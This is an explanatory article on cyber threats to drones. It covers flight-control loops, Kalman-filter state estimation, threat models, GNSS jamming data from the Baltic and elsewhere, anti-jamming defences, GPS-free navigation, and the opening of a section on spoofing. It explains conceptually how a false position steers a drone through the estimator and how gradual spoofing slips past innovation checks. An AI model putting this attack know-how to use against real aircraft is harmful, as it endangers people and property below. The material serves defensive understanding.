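# Cyber threats to drones and how they differ from threats to ground-based machine-learning systems

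## How a drone senses, decides and moves, and where an attacker can reach it

A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no pilot on board. A remote pilot or an onboard computer flies it, and most modern drones use both. Small drones inspect infrastructure, survey land and carry parcels. The company Zipline uses them to deliver blood and vaccines in Rwanda and Ghana. A drone system includes the aircraft, the ground station, the radio links and the online services. It is a cyber-physical system, meaning one in which computers read sensors and move physical things, as in a car or a power plant.

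Cyber threats to drones are deliberate attempts to corrupt a drone's chain of measuring, deciding and moving. Some closely resemble attacks on any networked computer. Others target the learned models that many drones use to recognise objects or choose a path. Much of the research on these attacks concerns models on the ground, in data centres, fixed cameras and cars, and how much of it applies to a drone depends on how the drone flies.

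### The parts of a drone system

The flight controller is the small computer that keeps the aircraft in the air. It reads the sensors and sends commands to the electronic speed controllers, which set the power of each motor. Its program, the autopilot, runs on an operating system built to finish each task on time. Security researchers often study two open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, because anyone can read their code. Closed commercial autopilots may differ in detail.

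PX4's *Basic Concepts* lists four sensors as the minimum: a gyroscope, which measures rotation; an accelerometer, which measures acceleration; a magnetometer, which acts as a compass; and a barometer, which gives height from air pressure. The gyroscope and accelerometer are inertial sensors, which need no outside signal. None of the four can place the drone on a map, so it also carries a satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver, which works out position from the arrival times of signals from systems such as GPS and Galileo. PX4 needs this or another source of global position for every automatic flight mode. Inertial and visual navigation can fill in for a while, but Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation*, regard satellite navigation as the only viable source of precise absolute position over longer periods.

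Many drones also carry cameras, range finders and a downward-facing motion camera that measures how fast the ground moves across its view. The images are usually processed on a companion computer, a second, more general-purpose machine that typically runs Linux. It also runs learned models, such as an object detector or, in some drones, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. In the search-and-rescue testbed of *RISCuer* (2020), a 70-gram companion computer detected objects and managed the mission. It could send the autopilot set-points, which are target attitudes, velocities or positions, and the autopilot tracked them. An autopilot of this kind does not check the detector's output against the image. Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework*, note that drone controllers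 typically treat commands and sensor inputs as trustworthy, so manipulated inputs can cause even a controller with no design fault to destabilise the aircraft.

The rest of the system is off the aircraft. The command link is the radio connection that carries the operator's commands to the drone and the drone's status reports back. It often uses the same unlicensed bands as Wi-Fi, or a mobile-phone network when the drone flies out of sight. The ground station at the other end may be one pilot's smartphone or a large facility whose staff manage a fleet. Several countries also require Remote ID, a broadcast of the drone's identity and position and its operator's location. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan by the US aviation and space agencies for commercial service suppliers to collect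 and exchange Remote ID and airspace information, so that many drones can share low airspace without burdening air traffic controllers. This traffic-management network is only partly in place.

### The fast loop and the slow loop

A multicopter, the common type of drone with several upward-facing rotors, tips over almost immediately if nothing corrects it. The flight controller therefore works in a closed loop. It measures, adjusts the motors and measures again, so each adjustment changes the next measurement. An error can shrink or grow with each pass, depending on the design and the quality of the measurements.

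Engineers nest one such loop inside another. The inner loop keeps the aircraft at the right attitude, meaning the angles at which it leans and points. The outer loop follows the route. They connect because an ordinary multicopter can only move sideways by leaning, so the output of the outer loop becomes the target of the inner one. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* set out the chain:

1. The position controller multiplies the distance from the target by a fixed number, and the result is a desired velocity, up to a set maximum.
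2. The velocity controller compares that with the estimated velocity and calls for an acceleration.
3. The software converts the acceleration into a tilt and a total thrust.
4. The attitude controller compares desired and estimated tilt and calls for a rate of rotation.
5. The rate controller produces the turning forces, which the software divides among the motors.

The later steps run more often than the earlier ones. Konapalli and colleagues reconstructed the timing from ArduPilot's code and found that the position controller runs 50 times a second, the velocity controller 100 times, and the attitude and rate controllers 400 times, or once every 2.5 milliseconds. *Design of a Trajectory Tracking Controller for a Nanoquadcopter* (2016) explains that the inner, faster loop should settle before it receives a new target from the outer loop, since otherwise the two get out of sync. On the very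 small drone in that work, the attitude controller ran 250 times a second and the rate controller 500 times.

The loops can also run on different machines. The aircraft in *Fast, Autonomous Flight in GPS-Denied and Cluttered Environments* (2017) ran its inner loop on the flight controller 400 times a second and its outer loop on the companion computer 200 times a second. With this setup, a compromised companion computer can affect the motors only through the thrust and attitude it requests, although an extreme request could still be dangerous.

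An attack's effect depends on which loop it reaches. False gyroscope readings enter the inner loop and leave very little time before the aircraft tumbles. A false position enters the outer loop, and the aircraft can fly level and steadily to the wrong place.

### The state estimator, and a false reading on its way through it

The position controller gets the drone's position from the state estimator, not directly from the satellite receiver. The estimator is a program, usually a Kalman filter, that combines sensor readings into one estimate of position, speed and attitude. In PX4's current version, it also estimates wind, terrain height and the slowly changing errors of the inertial sensors.

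ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* describes the procedure for an early version of the filter, on which the present versions build. The program starts with a prediction. It adds up the measured rotation to get the attitude, uses the attitude to convert the measured accelerations into north, east and down components, corrects for gravity, and then adds up acceleration to get velocity and velocity to get position. Every small sensor error is added up too, so after a few seconds the velocity and position are too inaccurate to use.

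So the program needs correcting from outside. When a satellite reading arrives, it subtracts the position it had predicted. The difference is the innovation, and the correction is a share of it:

**new estimate = prediction + gain × innovation**

The gain depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. For a single quantity that a sensor measures directly, the matrix formula in Konapalli and colleagues reduces to *K = P / (P + R)*, where *P* is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction and *R* that of the measurement. The gain is near 0 when the prediction is much more certain than the measurement. It approaches 1 as the prediction becomes less certain, which moves the estimate most of the way to the reading.

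Suppose a drone is hovering exactly over a mark and its predicted position is correct, with a typical error of 0.4 metres. A standard satellite receiver has a typical horizontal error of about 0.8 metres, according to PX4, so *P* is 0.16, *R* is 0.64 and the gain is 0.2. If an attacker's signal shifts the reading 2 metres to the east, the innovation is 2 metres and the new estimate puts the drone 0.4 metres east of the mark, though it has not moved. To correct this apparent error, the position controller commands a velocity to the west, the velocity controller commands a westward acceleration, and the attitude controller commands a lean to the west. The motors on the east side speed up and the drone moves west off the mark, with every component working as designed.

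The inertial sensors register this movement accurately, but they measure changes of motion and cannot be used to detect that the starting point was wrong. The next false reading is again 2 metres east of the drone's true position. If the gain stays at 0.2, each reading moves the error in the estimate a fifth of the way from its current value to the attacker's 2-metre offset. The error is 0.4 metres after the first reading, 0.72 after the second, 0.98 after the third and about 1.8 after the tenth. The loops settle when the estimate matches the target, with the drone actually 2 metres west of it. The innovation is then back to zero, and a map that displays the drone's own estimate shows it where it should be.

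Unlike this one-dimensional example, a real filter uses one innovation to correct several quantities at once, so a false position can also disturb the estimates of velocity, tilt and gyroscope error. Autopilots run statistical tests on the innovation and discard readings too far from the prediction, though the 2-metre difference in this example would pass a limit of three standard deviations. The estimator cannot discard readings indefinitely, because the inertial prediction soon drifts. PX4's default setting assumes that satellite navigation is generally reliable, so if the estimator has gone too long without accepting a reading and has no other source of position, it resets to the satellite position.

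### Threat models, and sorting attackers by reach

Judging whether someone can attack a given drone requires a threat model, which states what needs protection, from whom, and what the attacker can reach, knows and wants. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence. A survey drone's footage may be what needs protection, but when a drone flies over a crowd, the people underneath come first.

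NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker is assumed to have full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker little or none, and a gray-box attacker something in between. Researchers assume full knowledge mainly to test a defence against the worst case. If a drone's autopilot is open source, that assumption is fairly realistic for the flight software, though the attacker may know little about the particular aircraft.

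Surveys sort the threats in different ways. The *UAS Cyber Security and Safety Literature Review* (2022), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration by the university consortium ASSURE, drew 41 threats from nearly 550 articles and grouped them by component: aircraft hardware, aircraft software, ground station, network link and server. *SoK* (Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh, 2026), which systematizes 1,899 studies on unmanned vehicles of all kinds, classifies attacks by communication channel and by phase of the vehicle's life. Both schemes are good for finding gaps in a design but less good at showing who could carry out an attack. ASSURE, for example, lists altered firmware (the software built into a device) under hardware when the attacker handles the aircraft, and under software when the attacker abuses the update process. The drone may end up with the same bad code, but the two attackers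 need different access. The table below therefore sorts threats by what the attacker can reach.

| Attacker's reach | What is exposed | Where and when the attacker acts |
|---|---|---|
| Radio range | Satellite receiver, command link, Remote ID | Near enough for the signal to arrive, usually during flight |
| The drone's field of view | Cameras, motion cameras, optical range sensors, and the models that use their data | In or beside the scene, sometimes before the drone arrives |
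| Network and services | Ground station, operator accounts, stored data, updates, traffic management | From any connected place, at any time |
| Supply chain | Parts, firmware, software, trained models, maintenance equipment | Before delivery or during maintenance |
| Captured aircraft | Logs, footage, stored keys, firmware, model parameters | With the aircraft in hand |

Attacks that use sound don't fit neatly into this scheme. Some gyroscopes respond to sound at particular pitches, but an attacker exploiting this generally has to get much closer than one using a radio.

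The network class includes people, because even a fully autonomous drone has staff who plan its flights. ASSURE points out that attackers can deceive these staff or use their stolen passwords. An attacker can also download a manufacturer's control app and look for weaknesses in it long before going near an aircraft.

The supply chain is difficult to secure because technicians tend to assume, wrongly, that the workshop's cables, memory cards and short-range wireless connections are safe. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh observe that operators load routes and geofences (virtual boundaries) through these same connections, so a weakness there exposes the flight plan as well as the firmware. ASSURE judges tampered software harder to find than tampered hardware because software inspection is more limited.

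### Loss of availability, integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers also sort attacks by what the victim loses. The US government's FIPS 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, uses three objectives set by law. Confidentiality is lost when someone discloses information without authority, integrity when someone improperly changes or destroys it, and availability when users cannot get timely and reliable access to it. NIST applies nearly the same division to machine-learning models.

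Jamming is the simplest attack on availability: the attacker transmits interference so that a receiver cannot use a radio signal. Spoofing attacks integrity by feeding a receiver or sensor a false signal that it accepts as true. Model manipulation also attacks integrity, by altering what a learned model sees, what it was trained on or its stored parameters so that it gives the answer the attacker wants. Zeng and colleagues write that in satellite navigation, jamming increases random errors while spoofing introduces a systematic bias. The state estimator handles random errors better because they partly cancel over many readings, whereas a steady bias goes into the estimate, as in the hovering example. According to PX4's documentation, its default setup uses a single estimator, and switching between sensors protects it against a limited number of faults, such as lost data, but not against inaccurate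 data too severe for the estimator and control loops to compensate for.

Drones also have fail-safes for many losses of availability. A fail-safe is an action the aircraft takes by itself when something is lost, such as hovering, returning home, landing or stopping its motors. PX4 has fail-safes for loss of the remote control, the ground station, the companion computer and the position estimate, among others. These reduce the danger but don't eliminate it, since a forced landing may be what the attacker wanted. Returning home also normally relies on satellite navigation, so an attacker who takes away both the command link and the satellite signal removes that option.

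An attacker can breach a drone's confidentiality without disturbing its flight. Copying the video stream does not change the innovation, which is the difference between the sensor readings the drone predicts and those it receives. Someone who picks up a crashed drone may also find its flight logs on a removable memory card. Remote ID broadcasts reveal the operator's location to strangers, but because rules require them, this does not count as unauthorized disclosure, even where it helps an attacker.

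### What "ground-based machine-learning system" covers

A ground-based machine-learning system is a learned model that runs on the ground. The term covers three quite different arrangements.

A model in a data centre receives text, images or other data over a network and returns an answer. In NIST's example, a cloud provider hosts the model as a service, and an attacker may only be able to send queries and read the replies, as any paying customer can. Data-centre systems also include large language models with access to company documents, or with tools to browse the web and run commands on a computer.

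A fixed device, such as a roadside camera that recognises vehicles or a face-recognition camera at a secure entrance, has its own sensor and stays in one place. An attacker can enter the scene in person. For example, NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that made face-recognition systems miss the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else.

In a road vehicle, the model's output can control steering or braking, so the car, like a drone, is a cyber-physical system with a closed loop. NIST cites a vision model that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs, and altered images that caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into the opposite lane.

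A model that interprets video for a drone in flight is part of the drone system even if it runs in a data centre on the ground, because its outputs go back over the link and change where the drone flies.

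## Jamming: losing satellite navigation or the command link

A small drone depends on two radio signals, satellite navigation and the command link, and jamming blocks one or both. The drone usually stays in the air, because the sensors that keep it level and at height don't need radio. The danger is that it may drift into an unsafe place, or come down in one when the battery runs low.

### Why satellite signals are easy to drown

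Navigation satellites orbit at about 20,000 kilometres. According to Zeng and colleagues, their signals can be as weak as −160 dBW (decibels relative to one watt) when they reach a drone's antenna, far below the receiver's thermal noise. Every 10 decibels (dB) is a factor of ten, so −160 dBW is a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. Thermal noise is the random signal that heat produces in any electronic circuit. Over the roughly 2 megahertz that the basic GPS signal occupies, this noise is about −141 dBW, some 80 times the power of the signal.

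A receiver can find a satellite's signal in the noise because each satellite repeats a known code. The receiver multiplies whatever the antenna picks up by its own copy of the code and adds up the results. When the copy lines up in time with the satellite's code, the satellite's contributions all have the same sign and accumulate, while the noise is positive as often as negative and mostly cancels. Interference mostly cancels too, so a receiver can tolerate a good deal of it, but if the interference is strong enough, the part that doesn't cancel hides the satellite's signal.

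Engineers express that level as the jamming-to-signal ratio, which compares the two powers at the receiver's antenna:

**jamming-to-signal ratio (dB) = 10 × log₁₀(jamming power ÷ signal power)**

At 0 dB the jamming and the satellite signal are equally strong, and at 70 dB the jamming is ten million times stronger, though still only a billionth of a watt at the receiver. Zeng and colleagues cite a test in which one older commercial receiver produced a valid position only 16% of the time at 65 dB and 14% at 70 dB.

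Jamming often makes a drone's position estimate less accurate before the drone loses it entirely. On the Polish coast in 2024, some interference events raised a monitoring receiver's error from 3–5 metres to more than 35 metres, according to the *Report on GNSS Interference in the Baltic Sea* (2025) by the Polish monitoring company GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University. Many survey and farming drones reach centimetre accuracy with corrections from a reference station on the ground, and Zeng and colleagues point out that jamming at the station can stop the corrections. The drone can then lose precision even while its own receiver works normally.

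A drone's main protection against jamming is its distance from the jammer. In free space, the jammer's received power falls with the square of the distance, so rejecting part of the interference has the same effect as moving the jammer further away. If a drone's antenna weakens signals from the jammer's direction by 20 dB and leaves the satellite signals alone, the jamming power falls to a hundredth, and the same jammer must come ten times closer to restore it. A jammer that could previously stop the drone from finding its position from 10 kilometres away must now come within 1 kilometre, and the area from which it can do harm shrinks by a factor of a hundred. Close to the ground, power often falls faster than the square of the distance, and the same 20 dB then reduces the jammer's range by less than a factor of ten.

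### How height exposes a drone to distant transmitters

Radio waves at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them. The distance to the radio horizon is roughly

**d ≈ 4.12 × √h**

with *d* in kilometres and the antenna's height *h* in metres. The constant allows for the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. If the transmitter is also raised, its own horizon distance adds to the receiver's.

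| Receiving antenna | Height | Reach of a transmitter at ground level | Reach of a transmitter on a 30-metre mast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car roof | 1.5 m | 5 km | 28 km |
| Monitoring probe in Gdynia | 15 m | 16 km | 39 km |
| Drone | 120 m | 45 km | 68 km |
| Airliner | 10,000 m | 412 km | 435 km |

The area of ground inside the horizon grows in direct proportion to height, so a drone at 120 metres has 80 times as much ground in radio view as the car, even before counting the buildings and trees that shield the car. The horizon distances are upper limits, because a transmitter inside the horizon still needs enough power to interfere, and a weak one may matter only within a few hundred metres.

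Observations around the Baltic fit the geometry well. *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026), from the Finnish regulator Traficom, reports daily interference at airliners' cruising height, smaller affected areas at lower flight levels and normal conditions on the ground, except locally near the eastern border and the eastern Gulf of Finland coast. It adds that drones might have trouble further inland. In ERR News' *Flight safety in Estonia not compromised by Russian GPS disruptions*, an Estonian air traffic controller explains that the interference passes above Tallinn Airport because the Earth's curve hides the source. At sea, Daily Sabah's *Russian GPS jamming, NATO attack fears raise alarm in Baltic region* quotes a Finnish coast guard commander as saying that jamming barely affects small boats, whose receivers sit low,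 and causes the worst problems on large ships.

Height is only part of the explanation. GPSPATRON compared its probe's readings with the position-quality data that airliners broadcast and found no clear correlation. The company suspects that a ship caused much of the interference near the ground. A strong distant transmitter can disturb airliners without reaching the harbour, while a weak local one can disturb receivers in the harbour without reaching airliners. A drone at 120 metres may be exposed to both, and neither an airliner nor a probe 15 metres above the sea measures what the drone would receive.

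### Constant, reactive and protocol-aware jamming

Constant jamming fills a channel with interference all the time. It takes the most power, and it suits attacks on satellite navigation because the satellites never stop transmitting. A command link sends data in short bursts, and a reactive jammer transmits only when it detects one. Sharifi and colleagues note that this can ruin a large share of the data with little transmission, which makes the jammer harder to detect. A monitor that measures background noise between bursts could miss it.

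Protocol-aware jamming exploits the rules that the drone and ground station use to communicate by radio. The attacker imitates valid messages or control signals so that the two lose synchronization. The most ambitious of these attacks try to take control of the drone, and the problem then becomes forged commands.

A command link also becomes easier to jam as the drone moves away from its operator, because the operator's signal fades, whereas satellite signals are about equally weak wherever the drone flies. In free space, a drone 2 kilometres from its pilot receives a hundredth of the power it received at 200 metres. This 20 dB loss raises the jamming-to-signal ratio by 20 dB if the jamming power reaching the drone stays the same. Interference near the drone blocks the operator's commands, while interference near the ground station blocks the video and status reports coming back.

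### What the drone does after each loss

When satellite readings stop, the state estimator continues from the inertial sensors alone, and its errors build up quickly. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds. If the estimated tilt is wrong by a tenth of a degree, part of gravity appears as a sideways acceleration of 0.017 metres per second squared. The resulting position error is less than a metre after 10 seconds, 31 metres after a minute and about 770 metres after five minutes.

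The aircraft can still hold its height and stay level. If the pilot has a working link and can see the drone directly or through usable video, manual flight is often possible. But a multicopter that only holds itself level drifts downwind, eventually at close to the speed of the wind, so the pilot has to correct continuously. Zeng and colleagues describe another fallback on some commercial drones, in which software uses the accelerations and rotations recorded during the flight to estimate the drone's position and plan a way home. This works best soon after the loss, for the reason shown by the drift calculation.

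A drone that loses only its command link can still determine its position. Sharifi and colleagues write that it then hovers, returns home or lands, depending on its settings. Hovering suits a brief interruption but uses up the battery. Landing ends the flight quickly, but the drone may come down on a road or in water. Returning home is usually the best option. It also brings the drone closer to the operator, where the command signal is stronger and the link may recover. However, many autopilots first make the drone climb to a set height to clear obstacles, which can expose it to interference from transmitters that were below the horizon.

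With both signals gone, the drone cannot return home. The autopilot has stored the coordinates of home, but without a reliable position of its own it cannot work out the direction and distance. Sharifi and colleagues find that most small drones rely on GPS alone to navigate home. The drone also cannot hover over a fixed point, and its pilot cannot take over. Without another source of position, the autopilot can do little except descend where it is.

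One attacker can jam both satellite navigation and the command link. Traficom reports that interference from Russian territory affects mobile networks as well as satellite navigation near Finland's south-eastern border. A drone controlled over a mobile network there could lose both its command link and its satellite positioning.

### How much interference there is

Most of the interference that monitoring stations record is accidental. The European Union's STRIKE3 project, which ran for three years from 2016, placed monitors at 50 sites in 20 countries. It detected more than 450,000 signals that could disturb satellite navigation, and experts judged only about 10% of them intentional, according to GPS World's *GPS jamming at UAV expo*. The rest seemed to come from malfunctioning electrical and mechanical equipment. The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Standardisation of GNSS Threat reporting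 and Receiver testing through International Knowledge Exchange*, adds that the great majority of the signals were too weak and brief to affect GPS tracking, though many hundreds caused a complete loss of position at the monitoring site.

Earlier STRIKE3 results look more serious. RNT Foundation's *8 Airports + 30 Days = 4,243 GPS Denial Events* (2018) reported that the project detected almost 21,000 events at eight airports, each monitored for 30 days. Of these, 4,243 denied service and 1,141 appeared deliberate. The two accounts probably count lost service differently. Even if every apparently deliberate event denied service, more than 3,000 of the airport outages, nearly three-quarters, had some other cause. A drone operator who plans only for malicious jamming therefore overlooks the more common cause of outages.

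At a drone industry trade show in San Diego in 2024, staff of a navigation company noticed strong interference on GPS frequencies that switched on and off and moved around the exhibition hall. They used a direction finder to trace it to a film crew's wireless microphone. According to GPS World, the crew could neither repair nor replace the microphone, and the interference continued intermittently until the show closed. The same article mentions survey drones elsewhere that crashed because of accidental interference.

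Around the Baltic, deliberate jamming is a much larger part of the problem. GPSPATRON's probe in Gdynia recorded 84 hours of interference between June and November 2024, about 2% of the time, and nearly all of it was jamming. Kusier (2026) reported in *Satellite navigation interference, intercepts and the shadow fleet* that two Polish stations detected highly probable or possible interference for 11.39% of June 2026. The stations and seasons differ, so the two percentages do not measure a trend. For a drone, the length of each event may matter more than the monthly share. The highly probable events in June 2026 lasted 5 hours and 44 minutes on average, far longer than a small multicopter can stay in the air, so hovering until the signal returned would not have worked.

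Traficom also observed more interference in spring 2026, partly because it had improved its monitoring. The agency attributes the interference to Russian jamming that protects important sites. ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability* quotes a Tallinn researcher who names drone attacks as the main threat to those sites and describes a reported network of smaller jammers on mobile-phone masts. Civilian drones within range are exposed to jammers designed to stop similar aircraft. Estonia's border guard has closed a 5-kilometre zone near the eastern border to flights because of the risk of accidents.

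Two episodes in November 2026 covered larger areas. On 3 November, aircraft reported degraded signals from the southern Baltic to the Black Sea. Libertad Digital's *¿Guerra electrónica contra Europa?* (2026) cautions that maps built from aircraft reports show where reception failed, not where the interference came from, and that allied anti-drone systems may have caused some of it. From 21 to 23 November, disruption affected signals around Stockholm, Gotland, Helsinki and Tallinn. A Swedish transport official said it was probably the first time the agency had seen so many disturbances over several days, according to Європейська правда's *Естонія, Швеція та Фінляндія зіткнулися зі збоями GPS, коли дрон атакував судно* (2026). Swedish authorities found no sign of a natural cause and had not named a culprit.

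Jamming is also no longer the only kind of interference in the region. GPSPATRON's *Shipborne Observations near the Kaliningrad Border* reports a shift towards counterfeit satellite signals.

### Which defences a small drone can carry

Many drone radios already have two defences against jamming of the command link, frequency hopping and direct-sequence spread spectrum. With frequency hopping, both ends switch channels rapidly in a shared sequence. If interference covers an eighth of the channels, about an eighth of the data fails and the radio can send it again. Direct-sequence spread spectrum, which satellite navigation also uses, spreads each piece of data over a wide band with a code, and the receiver recombines it. Spreading by a factor of 100 weakens interference by about 20 dB relative to the signal, so by the earlier calculation a jammer must be ten times nearer to have the same effect.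 Sharifi and colleagues rate both methods highly suitable for small drones because they add little hardware or computation. A jammer can still cover the whole band or adapt to the hopping pattern.

Neither method can be added to satellite navigation, because the satellites determine the form of the signal. Raising the transmitter's power is also possible only for the command link, and it drains a battery quickly because gaining 10 dB takes ten times the power.

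A satellite receiver can instead use an adaptive notch filter, which finds a narrow band of interference and removes it. The filter adds no weight if the receiver's processor can run it, and Zeng and colleagues consider it practical for drones with limited resources. A badly tuned filter distorts the satellite signal and shifts the measured distances. The filter is of little use against noise spread over the whole satellite band, since removing the noise would remove the signal as well. A receiver that uses several satellite systems and frequencies is more likely to find one that is not jammed, but wideband jamming can remove this advantage too.

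Signal-nulling antennas work against wideband noise because they separate signals by direction. The receiver combines the outputs of several antenna elements so that signals from the jammer's direction cancel. Designers usually space the elements about half a wavelength apart, or 9.5 centimetres at the main GPS frequency, and each element needs its own radio circuit. The surveys disagree on whether drones can carry such arrays. Sharifi and colleagues call them unsuitable for small drones, while Zeng and colleagues recommend arrays with a few elements for medium-sized ones. Size explains much of the disagreement. Sharifi and colleagues count any drone under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) as small, which includes both a pocket-sized camera drone and a cargo aircraft that could lift the array fairly easily.

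A lighter design puts a metal enclosure around the satellite antenna, which can block signals that arrive at low angles. This suits an aircraft with satellites above it and most jammers below, but only while it stays roughly level. *Radiation Pattern Reconfigurable FAS-Empowered Interference-Resilient UAV Communication*, a 2025 paper, proposes another lighter design, a command-link antenna that uses a single radio circuit and can change how sensitive it is in different directions. Its stored patterns need about 1 megabyte of memory, and the paper argues that existing prototypes fit within a multirotor's limits on size, weight and power, but the performance results come from simulation. Any nulling antenna can cancel signals from only a limited number of directions, and an array of four elements can cancel at most three independent ones. A drone's height is again a disadvantage against a network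 of many small jammers, because more of them are in view at once.

A second command link requires another radio, which adds weight and uses power. Sharifi and colleagues find extra links and relays effective for fleets, where one drone can pass messages to another. The benefit depends on the links failing separately, and two radios in the same unlicensed band offer little protection against interference across that band. A mobile network is a better second link in most places, though not near the Finnish border, where interference also reaches mobile frequencies. Mobile networks rely on satellites for timing, but this is less of a concern in Finland, where Traficom's rules require them to withstand at least two weeks without satellite signals.

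These defences are hard to compare because researchers have no standard test. Sharifi and colleagues note that studies differ in the jammers they model, their assumptions about the radio channel and how they measure success.

### Flying without satellites

A drone can also estimate its position without satellites. The most common method is visual-inertial odometry, which tracks how features in the camera image move from frame to frame and combines this with inertial measurements. The position error grows mainly with the distance flown, and much more slowly than with inertial sensors alone, but it has no limit unless the drone recognises a place it has already passed or matches its surroundings to a map.

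Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025), in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*, tested such a combination in a German competition. The rules required a drone under 25 kilograms to follow a 9-kilometre course below 25 metres without satellite navigation, and banned reconnaissance flights. The team's drone used a camera and inertial sensors for odometry. A laser scanner measured the heights of nearby objects, and the software matched the edges of tall ones, such as buildings and trees, to an existing elevation map. The drone won the competition, flew for kilometres over urban, forest and open ground, and drifted much less than it would have with odometry alone. It needed no graphics processor but carried a laser scanner, two cameras and a small desktop-class computer. The team also had to isolate the inertial sensors from motor vibration, and found the compass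 unreliable over steel-reinforced concrete.

At greater heights, a drone without satellite navigation may be able to find its position using only a camera and a map. Terlizzi and Fathian (2026), in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments*, tested this with images from seven drone flights at about 100 metres. A learned model marked the buildings in the images, and the software compared their shapes and arrangement with a public database of building outlines. It found the right location in all seven flights when the search area was 113 or 254 square kilometres, and in five of the seven when it was 452. The final errors ranged from about 4 to 41 metres, which is accurate enough to return a drone to its neighbourhood but not to deliver a parcel to a doorstep. The method also works only where there are buildings below.

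Camera-based navigation is harder over open water, because the camera can mistake the motion of the waves for the drone's. The US Naval Postgraduate School and the company Rhoman Aerospace tested a camera-inertial system on a ScanEagle, a fixed-wing reconnaissance drone, during a six-hour flight off California. The company reported drift below 0.5% of the distance flown, according to Chip.pl's *Oślepili drona nad otwartym oceanem. Sześć godzin później wynik zaskoczył* (2026). That would be under 25 metres on a 5-kilometre delivery and under 500 metres on a 100-kilometre patrol. The testers did not disclose how much of the flight took place without GPS. In a separate US Navy demonstration, a drone used cameras and motion sensors to land on a moving ship without GPS or a pilot, as Eurasia Review's *US Navy Demonstrates Successful Drone Ship Landing Without GPS* reports.

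Magnetic navigation matches tiny variations in the Earth's magnetic field to a map, so it does not need a visible scene. Northrop Grumman flew such a system on its Lumberjack drone in 2026. New Atlas' *Quantum compass takes flight on Northrop’s Lumberjack drone* gives no accuracy figure. The aircraft weighs up to 131 kilograms at take-off, so the flight is weak evidence of whether a small drone could carry such a system.

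Losing satellite navigation in a test is usually simpler than losing it to a jammer. The competition ruled it out, and the ScanEagle team simulated its loss. Under real jamming, readings may become noisy, vanish and return, and the estimator has to stop using them at the right time. Few places allow researchers to test this outdoors. The largest open-air exercise is Norway's annual Jammertest, where participants know the position, power and waveform of every transmitter. Most other outdoor jamming is illegal or military, as *Complexity-Scalable Direct Geolocation and Cancellation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers* (2026) notes, so its details are unknown or only partly public. Official tests also carry risks, and US investigators are examining whether one contributed to a fatal air-ambulance crash in New Mexico in May 2026.

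Of all these defences, an independent position source is the most useful for a drone that has lost both signals, because it lets the drone return home. The ScanEagle test simulated the loss of both signals, and the onboard computer continued the planned mission without commands from the ground. The weight and power needs of the extra sensors and computer are still the obstacle for the smallest drones, and a camera-based system also needs light, clear air and recognisable features in view.

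## Spoofing satellite navigation: a false position the drone believes

When jamming cuts off satellite navigation, the autopilot can detect the loss and start a fail-safe. A spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position, often with a strong signal and plenty of satellites, so a fail-safe meant for a lost position does not start, and the aircraft keeps steering by coordinates the attacker has chosen.

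### How a receiver turns arrival times into a position

Each navigation satellite carries an atomic clock. It broadcasts a repeating code and a message that gives the satellite's orbit and the time of transmission. A receiver that knows when a signal left and when it arrived can multiply the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance. Light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, and the cheap clock in a receiver is not nearly accurate enough for that. Its error changes every measured distance by the same amount, so engineers call the results pseudoranges:

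**pseudorange = true distance + speed of light × receiver clock error**

The receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, and therefore needs at least four satellites.

A one-dimensional example with two satellites shows how false timing produces a false position. Suppose one satellite is far to the east of a drone and the other far to the west. If the eastern signal arrives 100 nanoseconds late, the eastern pseudorange grows by 30 metres. The only solution that fits both measurements moves the drone's computed position 15 metres west and changes the clock error by the equivalent of 15 metres. If both signals arrive 100 nanoseconds late, the position stays the same and the whole delay goes into the clock error. An attacker therefore needs to control only the differences between arrival times. According to *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (Motallebighomi, Sathaye and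 colleagues, 2022), the position computed by real receivers also moves when one satellite's signal is delayed, but not when all the signals are delayed equally.

The codes and message formats of open civil signals are public, so anyone can build a receiver or imitate the signals. Military GPS signals use a longer, secret code. As with jamming, a modest transmitter nearby can overpower the weak civil signals, and the receiver then locks onto the counterfeit signals.

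Spoofing now takes less skill than it once did. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build a sophisticated spoofer from scratch with a year's work. Ten years later, Motallebighomi and colleagues put the equipment cost of a simple attack below $100, because of cheap programmable radios and public software.

### Abrupt and gradual takeover

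In a simple attack, the receiver usually loses the genuine signals, locks onto the counterfeit ones and reports a sudden jump in position. The inertial sensors have measured no such movement, so the reported position differs greatly from the one the state estimator predicted, and the estimator can reject it.

A gradual takeover avoids the jump. The counterfeit signals at first match the genuine ones at the drone's antenna, so the receiver switches to them without losing its lock. The false position starts to drift only after the switch. *SemperFi* (Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues) cites earlier work showing that this drift can stay small enough to pass the estimator's tests. This method demands much more of the attacker, who must know the antenna's position to within metres before the attack starts.

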